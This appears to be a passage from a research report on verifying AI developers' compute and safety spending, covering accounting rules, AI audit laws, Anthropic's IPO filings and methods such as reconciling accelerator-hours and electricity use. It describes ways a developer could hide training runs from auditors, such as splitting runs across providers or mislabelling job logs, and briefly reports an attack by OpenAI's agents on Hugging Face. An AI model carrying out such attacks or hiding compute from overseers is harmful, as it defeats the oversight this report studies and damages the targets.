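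Companies usually record the cost of computing power that serves paying customers under a different heading, the cost of revenue. If a company uses the same chips to serve customers and train models, it has to divide their cost between the two headings, and a reader can't check how it did so.

Segment reporting rules require a little more detail. A segment is a part of the business whose results the top executive reviews separately. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, now requires listed companies to publish each segment's significant expenses if the top executive regularly receives figures for them, even when the whole company is one segment. If the chief executive gets a monthly figure for compute but none for safety research, for instance because the company never adds it up, the company may have to publish its compute spending but won't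 have to publish its safety spending.

Starting with their 2027 accounts, a further FASB rule will require most listed companies to split each main expense heading into items such as staff pay and depreciation, the yearly share of an asset's cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and development, of which $2 billion is pay and $1.5 billion is depreciation on chips it owns. It will publish those two figures and describe the other $6.5 billion, including any rented computing power, in words. A developer that owns its chips will therefore reveal more about compute than one that rents the same number, although the depreciation figure will also cover buildings and office furniture.

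### OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI used to publish its spending on cloud computing, a figure that these rules leave out. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and American non-profits must make their yearly tax return, Form 990, available to the public. The form breaks spending down by type and lists the five highest-paid outside contractors. On its return for 2017, OpenAI reported spending $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses.

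In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a company that could take investors' money. Its researchers continued to rent computers, but companies' tax returns are confidential, so the equivalent figures stopped being public just as the sums became much larger. The non-profit kept filing its form, which covers its own spending but not the company's detailed costs.

The old figures have limits too. A non-profit's managers fill in the form, and the law doesn't require an independent auditor to check each line. The "cloud computing" entry also doesn't separate training from other uses. Still, an outsider in 2018 could learn more about OpenAI's compute spending, for free, than a large investor might learn about an ordinary private company's spending without negotiating for the information.

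### When silence reveals bad news

A developer can publish its spending voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why, under certain conditions, nearly every firm should make similar disclosures.

Suppose five firms have quality scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know the scores but not which firm has which, and each firm can either prove its score for free or say nothing. If all five are silent, customers assume the average, 3, so the firms with 4 and 5 publish. Customers then know that the silent firms have 1, 2 or 3 and assume 2, so the firm with 3 publishes. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the firm with 2 publishes. Only the worst firm stays silent, and customers can work out its score.

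The argument fails if firms can't prove the figure, if publishing it is expensive, or if customers don't realise that the firm has it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews other explanations for silence. A firm may avoid collecting a figure so that nobody can ask for it. It may withhold a good result because publishing it would lead people to expect one every year. Some firms are so well regarded that they don't need to prove anything. According to the American Economic Association's summary of later research, many of the cleanest restaurants choose not to display their hygiene inspection grades.

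Several of these conditions don't hold for AI developers. A rival could use a detailed compute budget to guess what a developer is building. Nobody can verify how much a developer spends on safety without a definition of safety spending, so a developer that spends a lot can't easily distinguish itself from one that defines the term broadly.

Jin and colleagues removed all these complications to test whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. They had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play a game in pairs for 45 rounds. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or report nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would have reported every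 number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the sender reported nothing.

Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. When receivers saw nothing, they guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average in the sessions where nobody told them the true number afterwards. That was too high, and it made silence profitable. The sender's payment in each round was

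110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4.

If a sender reports a 2 and the receiver believes it, the sender gets about 17 units. If the sender skips reporting and the receiver guesses 2.28, the sender gets about 29. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average. But receivers underestimated how often senders with 2s and 3s reported them, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3.

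In one version of the game, players learned the true number after every round. The average guess when the sender reported nothing fell to 1.9. At that guess, a sender who hid a 2 would get about 12 units, less than for reporting it. Behaviour in this version eventually matched the theory. Swapping roles without this feedback made little difference, and showing players overall reporting rates near the end didn't make their behaviour fully match the theory either.

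We can't tell from a laboratory game how large the effect would be among investors or regulators, who have more at stake and more time to think. But the public almost never gets the kind of feedback that worked. People who assume that a silent developer spends an average amount on safety may not learn the true figure for years, if at all. An article on VoxEU about this research suggests that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A regulator could ask every large developer the same question about spending and publish a list of those that declined to answer.

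### What AI laws reach

Governments have begun to impose duties specifically on AI developers. These duties mostly concern safety practices, and a developer can meet nearly all of them without publishing any cost figures.

| Measure | Status in early October 2026 | Does it reach spending? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models; Commission can fine their developers from August 2026 | Computing power and energy used in training, but not money | European Commission |
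| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Whether risk management has enough resources, with no minimum | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, safety practices only | The public, with redactions, and state officials |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, safety practices only | The public, with redactions, and state officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Only if the developer's own safety framework covers it | The auditor; others get a redacted report |
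| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Neither spending nor safety practices directly | The state receives reports from approved bodies |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No announced duty on spending; covers internal controls | No announced right of public access |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Depends on the access each developer grants | The evaluators, and others if the developer agrees |

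The EU has the strongest powers to demand information. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission can request this documentation. It can also ask for access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

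An engineer could use the training figures to estimate what the training cost. But the figures describe a particular model, so they can leave out the many experiments that never became part of it and the computing power used to serve customers afterwards. The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may never see the figures.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering safety spending. Its safety chapter commits signatories to giving the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The Commission could ask a signatory how it decided that 50 people were enough, but the code doesn't set a number that would count as appropriate.

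California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to state officials. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

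### The Illinois audit

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, and that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning count toward that total.

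Each year the developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the framework rules. The auditor must have experience working with AI safety experts. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The audit rules also include no back-checks.

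The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. The final report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods.

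The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If an unredacted report reaches them, the Act exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, but DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to demand one. The developer therefore decides first what its regulator can read. It must explain its redactions and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, so a court or a later investigation might still obtain it.

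The Act doesn't mention a safety budget, but it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. If a developer promised in its framework to give safety researchers 10% of its computing power, the auditor would have to test that promise. A developer can avoid such a test by leaving numbers out of its framework. The auditor would also have a reason to look at resources when assessing whether senior staff have the power to put the framework into practice.

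An auditor also needs to know which models the framework should cover. If the developer supplies the list, the auditor needs records of all the computing power the developer used, matched to specific training runs, to check that the list is complete. The right to "reasonably necessary" materials might include those records, but the developer could dispute that.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion of turnover. As in Gujarat, honest reports will change behaviour mainly if developers expect the regulator to act on them.

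### Deciding who may audit

California has so far concentrated on the auditors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to select and regulate "independent verification organisations" by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations, which have proven expertise in assessing AI risks, will report yearly to the agency and the legislature. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this presumption, so developers have one less reason to hire a verifier, but they also cannot get that protection by hiring a lenient one.

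A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The two laws determine who can claim to be a proper AI auditor in California, but neither requires developers to give one access. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would both have the government license verifiers and require large developers to hire them, but members of Congress had released it only for discussion.

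Two voluntary schemes followed in September 2026. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord can't be enforced in court. Internal controls are the right place to look for a missing invoice or an unrecorded training run, but the announced terms don't require the companies to report either to outsiders.

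Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who is in the building every day could notice a safety team repeatedly waiting for computing power, which a yearly visitor might miss. American defence auditors similarly ask employees what they are working on that day. Their access comes with the government's contracts, though, while an evaluator who depends on a promise can lose access when the company changes its mind.

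### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ enormously in what they could have found. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, numbered AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level adds access to the one below it:

| Level | Length | Access relevant to compute | Hidden computing it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The developer's own statements about training | Any undisclosed training run | $300,000–$600,000 |
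| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs and careful fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs of all computing, with cryptographic proof of their origin | Runs hidden by tampering with the monitoring or by several parties colluding | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests on the chips and short-notice inspections | Only runs hidden by wholly new methods | Several million dollars a year |

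At AAL-1, the auditor tests one AI system through an interface like the one customers use, but with some of its safety filters switched off. The auditor also reads selected documents and interviews a few key staff. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks. Such a conclusion is close to limited assurance in accounting, and it depends heavily on what managers told the auditor.

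At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that the audited model is the one customers actually use. The auditor can catch sloppy work and gaps between policy and practice, but still assumes that the sampled parts are representative and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. An AAL-2 audit is therefore poorly suited to finding deliberately hidden spending. Financial auditors, by contrast, have to plan for material fraud, though they sometimes miss it.

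At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision and follow the developer's use of computing power as it happens. The auditor could then state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. As in reconciling a bank account, the auditor compares the total computing power available with the listed uses and asks about the difference. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at this level. AAL-4 adds several independent audit teams and rewards for informants who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. It is meant for cases such as a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

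In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It said AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments, and that both dates were uncertain. Its cost estimates are very rough. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. An auditor who used its access provisions fully could do much of the work AAL-2 requires, but a less thorough one could do no more than read the framework and interview the people who wrote it.

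### Cost, secrets and box-ticking

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected that the Illinois audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of this objection. Start-ups below it wouldn't need an audit, and even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest covered company no more than 0.2% of its revenue. Smaller suppliers could still face audit costs if their customers began to expect audits.

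A serious investigation can also be too expensive for the investigator. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI provided them free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor who needs such a gift from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. A public fund for computing power would remove that reason.

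Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a developer's computing records could reveal its plans, and several rivals may share one auditor. Companies already take similar risks when they negotiate a merger. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team", a group that may read a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would be useful. They also suggest that auditors, like those in finance, should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Otherwise a developer could claim trade secrecy just to hide an embarrassing figure.

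A representative of TechNet, an association of technology executives, raised a different concern about the Illinois bill, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) are less confident. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, they argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. The audits begin about 18 months after the Act's signing, and the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which nobody has yet written for AI safety.

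Without such standards, auditors may end up checking whatever is easiest, such as whether the developer updated its framework on time. Brundage's group shares this worry and proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. That would help with careless audits, but even a careful auditor can test only the promises a framework contains. In Chile, public buyers responded to audits by moving to contracts with fewer steps to check, and developers could respond similarly by writing vaguer frameworks. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every framework to include a few figures, such as the share of computing power used for safety research, though they would first have to agree on what counts as safety research.

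## Verifying what an AI developer spends on compute

Testing a promise to give safety researchers 10% of a developer's computing power requires a reliable figure for the total. Until recently, outsiders had to estimate that total for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC so that it could sell shares to the public, and the filing had to include its compute costs.

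### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company added third-quarter results on 2 November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration effective the next day, and it completed the share sale on 20 November.

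Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, which leaves roughly $9.8 billion for the third quarter alone. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, also gives nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The two results agree because both come from Anthropic's own figures, so neither confirms the other. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are also unaudited.

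The prospectus gives the total and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom’s Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the rest:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
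| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.33 billion** | **$8.95 billion** |

About two-thirds of the money therefore went into a single category that outsiders can't break down. It includes training Anthropic's released models, failed experiments, and employees' use of Claude. That use may be large, since Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September.

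Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Its allocation method affects how profitable Claude looks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs. Counting $500 million of serving compute as research would have raised that to about 88%, and counting the same amount of research compute as serving would have lowered it to 82%. Total compute spending and the operating loss would have been the same either way. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its method to raise this figure, but a company about to sell shares has a reason to make serving look cheap, so an auditor should test the method.

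### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

Anthropic has also agreed to buy or lease far more compute than it uses now. Several totals for these agreements have circulated:

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $320.0 billion | Obligations in the prospectus's contractual table, as amended on 2 November |
| At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
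| $782–807 billion | Outsiders' sum of the deals named in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, as reported on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as reported on 10 November |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the outside tallies as fixed debts, because they combine commitments with spending that may never happen. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total also depends on conditions or falls under contracts that Anthropic can end, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) in the investor newsletter AdValorem. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed amount, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains.

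Anthropic's compute commitments run to 2045, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The most useful figure for checking current spending is the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026), because a verifier can compare it with invoices within a year.

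### Estimating OpenAI's spending from outside

OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, so outsiders have to piece together its compute spending from its suppliers' accounts. Listed suppliers publish the value of contracted work they have not yet done. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion total, or some $280 billion. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced contracts with OpenAI in 2025 worth up to $22.4 billion. Oracle disclosed a cloud contract in June 2025 worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, but didn't name the customer. Journalists later identified the customer as OpenAI.

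Adding these figures together wouldn't give OpenAI's spending in any one year, because they cover different periods and part of the money depends on data centres that the suppliers haven't built yet. They also leave out suppliers that don't publish accounts.

Suppliers' filings are incomplete for Anthropic too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Google's and Amazon's filings include their Anthropic deals only within larger totals, while SpaceX's prospectus lists a smaller deal at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's prospectus puts its payments to SpaceX's AI business at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. SpaceX sold its shares in June, months before Anthropic filed, so the two companies may have expanded the deal in between. A verifier would need the signed amendment before deciding whether the $1.85 billion monthly difference was an error.

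Epoch AI's researchers estimated, largely from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Josh You, a researcher there, now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. A small error in the growth rate soon becomes a large error in estimated spending. Starting from $7 billion in 2024, OpenAI would spend $63 billion in 2026 if its spending tripled each year, but $44 billion if it grew two and a half times a year. An outsider can use such estimates to judge whether OpenAI spends closer to $5 billion or $50 billion a year, but not to check a claim that it spent $50 billion when it spent $45 billion.

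### Cash, expense, capacity and use

Even with full access to a developer's books, honest people can disagree about how much compute it bought. They may count the cash it paid, the expense it recorded, the capacity it reserved, or the computing it actually did.

Suppose a developer pays $1.2 billion in January 2026 to use 50,000 chips from July 2026 to June 2027:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $1,200 million | $0 |
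| Expense recorded | $605 million | $595 million |
| Capacity available | 221 million accelerator-hours | 217 million accelerator-hours |
| Capacity used | 188 million accelerator-hours | 195 million accelerator-hours |

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour. Someone who looked only at bank statements would conclude that the developer bought no compute in 2027.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and records the expense as the capacity becomes available. A chip that sits idle therefore adds as much to the expense as a busy one. What Anthropic owes for capacity it doesn't want depends on the contract. The terms below come from Tom’s Hardware, with Google's total updated from Rijo:

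| Supplier | Value of the deal | If Anthropic doesn't want the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | It still owes a minimum amount |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | It still owes a minimum amount |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | It can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | It can cancel only in limited cases, but pays only for capacity delivered and accepted |

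Leases can also make a developer's recorded compute expenses differ from its payments to suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment containing Google's chips from Broadcom for about $161.2 billion, excluding interest. Under American accounting rules, a company treats some leases much like purchases on credit. If a developer leased $5 billion of chips this way for five years, it would record about $1 billion of depreciation a year and report the interest separately. Someone adding up the developer's compute expenses could therefore miss the interest included in its payments to the supplier.

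Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a $26 billion private share sale planned alongside the public one, Observer reported. Such relationships can keep compute spending off bank statements. If a cloud provider buys $3 billion of a developer's shares and pays half in cash and half in computing credits, the developer's bank receives $1.5 billion, and no money moves when the developer uses the credits. A reseller could similarly deduct the developer's compute bill from the customer payments it passes on. The auditor should therefore ask each provider for a statement of everything the developer used, at full price, before credits and deductions.

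A company can also have positive cash flow while reporting a loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the period at positive $3.9 billion. A gap like this can arise when customers pay early or when the company defers payments to suppliers.

A larger bill does not always mean more computing. In the third quarter, about half of Anthropic's compute expense, $5.0 billion, was for capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. At $2.50 an hour, $5 billion would buy 2 billion accelerator-hours, but at $4 it would buy only 1.25 billion. Spending therefore grew faster than computing power from the second quarter to the third.

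### Counting accelerator-hours

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by counting accelerator-hours before counting money. Brundage and colleagues propose this compute accounting for their higher assurance levels.

The auditor begins with a list of chips. If the developer owns them, the auditor can walk through the data centre, scan serial numbers from the racks and compare them with the manufacturer's delivery records. If the developer rents them, the auditor uses external confirmation, asking each provider how many chips of each type the developer had and on which dates. The auditor should compile the list of providers from several sources, such as bank payments, credits received and the login details that engineers use.

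Suppose the developer had 100,000 chips of one type for a full year:

100,000 × 8,760 hours = 876 million accelerator-hours.

The auditor then compares this with the invoices, which should total $2.19 billion at a contract price of $2.50 an hour. If they total $2.4 billion, the extra $210 million might be for data storage or more expensive short-term rentals. It might also be for another 84 million accelerator-hours that a provider left out of its reply.

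Next come the job logs. When an engineer starts a training run or an experiment, scheduling software normally records which chips it used, when it started and stopped, and which project it belonged to. If the logs account for 760 million accelerator-hours, 116 million remain, about 13% of the total. After some investigation, the result might look like this:

| Explanation | Accelerator-hours | Supporting evidence |
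|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and breakdowns | 30 million | Providers' outage records and refunds |
| Idle chips | 40 million | Readings of chip activity and power |
| Jobs that crashed before the software logged them | 20 million | Error reports and partly saved files |
| Still unexplained | 26 million | None |

The last line is only 3% of the year's capacity, but it could hide the training of a very large model. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and 26 million accelerator-hours provide 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Without the investigation, the full 116 million accelerator-hours could hide a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also above the 10²⁶ threshold in the Illinois law.

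To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would have to account for all but about 7 million accelerator-hours, or 0.8% of capacity. An ordinary financial audit isn't designed to be that precise. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was almost $40 billion, annualized. A 1% error would be about $400 million, which at $2.50 an hour would pay for 160 million accelerator-hours, enough for a run of more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

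Sampling works better here than for payments, because no single accelerator-hour is much larger than another. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take up about 0.8% of the year's accelerator-hours in the example. By checking about 380 random accelerator-hours from the providers' records against the developer's logs, the auditor would have a 95% chance of sampling the hidden run at least once. The auditor also needs readings of chip activity to tell idle hours from hidden ones.

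This test finds missing log entries but not false ones. An engineer could label a secret training run "customer traffic" or "failed job". The "failed job" label is easier to disprove, since a job that really failed stops using the chips. To check the "customer traffic" label, the auditor could compare the supposed traffic with the number of requests customers paid for.

Auditing a real developer would also require a way to combine hours from different chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and doesn't publish how many of each. A new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several. The auditor can use each type's rated speed to convert its hours into a common unit, but the developer's software may not reach that speed. It is therefore safer to reconcile the hours for each type separately before converting them.

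### Checking against the electricity meter

Chips use much more power when they are busy, so the auditor can also estimate the number of busy hours from the electricity bill. Assume that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 when idle. If the logs are right and the other 116 million hours were idle, the data centre should have used

760 million × 1.4 + 116 million × 0.5 = 1,122 million kilowatt-hours.

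If the meter shows 1,200 million, solving the same equation for busy hours gives about 847 million, 87 million more than the developer logged.

The discrepancy could come from unrecorded work, but a 7% error in the assumed power use would also explain it. If a busy chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, the meter reading implies 762 million busy hours, almost exactly what the logs show. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by running a known job on some of the chips and measuring the power it takes, much as Olken's team did with its test roads. Power use also varies between jobs and with the weather, so the auditor should repeat the measurement.

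Electricity meters are more useful for detecting large discrepancies than small ones. If the logs show no work for a week while the data centre draws nearly full power, the auditor has good reason to ask why. But a meter covers a whole building, so when several customers rent chips there, the auditor needs readings for individual racks, which the provider may not keep or want to share.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. Auditors would have easier access at a developer's own site, where they could count the chips and read the meters without asking a cloud provider. But they would lose the provider's independent record of usage and have to rely more on the chip manufacturer and the electricity company.

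### Estimating the size of a training run

The EU threshold depends on how many operations went into a particular model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission describes two ways to estimate this. The first starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the training run in seconds, *H* the chip's maximum speed and *U* the average share of that speed it achieved. If a developer used 20,000 chips for 60 days, with the speeds assumed above, the run took

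20,000 × 5.18 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second method starts from the model. For the usual type of language model, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trained on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is again about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case the developer should count only those.

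The developer may choose its method, but an auditor should use both, since they rely on different records. Suppose the developer claims that it trained the 400-billion-parameter model on only 3.5 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If the provider confirms that the run occupied 20,000 chips for 60 days, the chips would have averaged about 8% of their maximum speed. Large training runs usually reach several times that speed, so the developer would have to explain the low figure or admit that it used more tokens.

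Both estimates have weak points. The auditor can work out the number of parameters from the size of the model's files, but has to take the number of tokens from the developer's records. The share of maximum speed also comes from the developer unless the auditor can read it from the chips. Under the guidelines, the total includes compute used after the main training run and compute used to generate artificial training data. These are easy to leave out because another team may have done the work months earlier. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.1 × 10²⁵ and still be within that margin.

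### Training runs split between providers

A developer could try to stay below a reporting limit by dividing a training run among several cloud providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large cash deposit to avoid a bank's reporting rules. It closely resembles contract splitting. The EU rules apply to the total number of operations across all providers, so splitting a run doesn't remove the developer's duty to report it, but it can prevent any one provider from noticing the run's full size.

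The simplest way to split a training run between providers is to do the parts one after another. Developers regularly save a copy of a partly trained model in case something breaks. They can train at one provider, move the saved copy to a second, and continue training there. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the copy takes up a few terabytes, which doesn't stand out among the data a large customer moves every day.

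Running the parts at the same time is harder, because chips in ordinary training exchange updates at every step, and an internet connection between distant data centres is too slow for this. But Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of chips can train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, with little loss of quality in their experiments. They tested small models, and it is less clear how well the method works for the largest ones. Still, an auditor can't assume that two sites trained different models because little data passed between them.

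A regulator could ask every compute provider to report customers that use more than a set amount. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a developer training a model with 10²⁵ would have to split the work across at least ten providers to avoid being reported. The regulator could look for customers that repeatedly stop just short of the limit, as Palguta and Pertold did with Czech contracts. It would also need to know who owns each customer, because the developer could rent chips through differently named companies. A lower limit would make splitting harder but would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

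Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic named nine suppliers or groups of suppliers in its prospectus and has said that customers want more computing than it can provide. An auditor with the developer's permission can ask every provider for usage records and add up the hours, which no single provider could do. The second EU formula also helps, because it uses the numbers of parameters and tokens, which are the same wherever the training took place. But someone has to know that a model exists before they can apply the formula to it.

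Very large runs are harder to hide. At the speeds assumed above, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days but would need about a month for 10²⁶. Few providers can supply that many chips, and each would notice gaining or losing a major customer for a month.

### What the chips were doing

An auditor can reconcile every accelerator-hour and still not know what the work was for. A provider charges the same price whether a customer trains a model, tests one for dangerous abilities or answers questions from the public, and electricity meters record only how much electricity the chips used.

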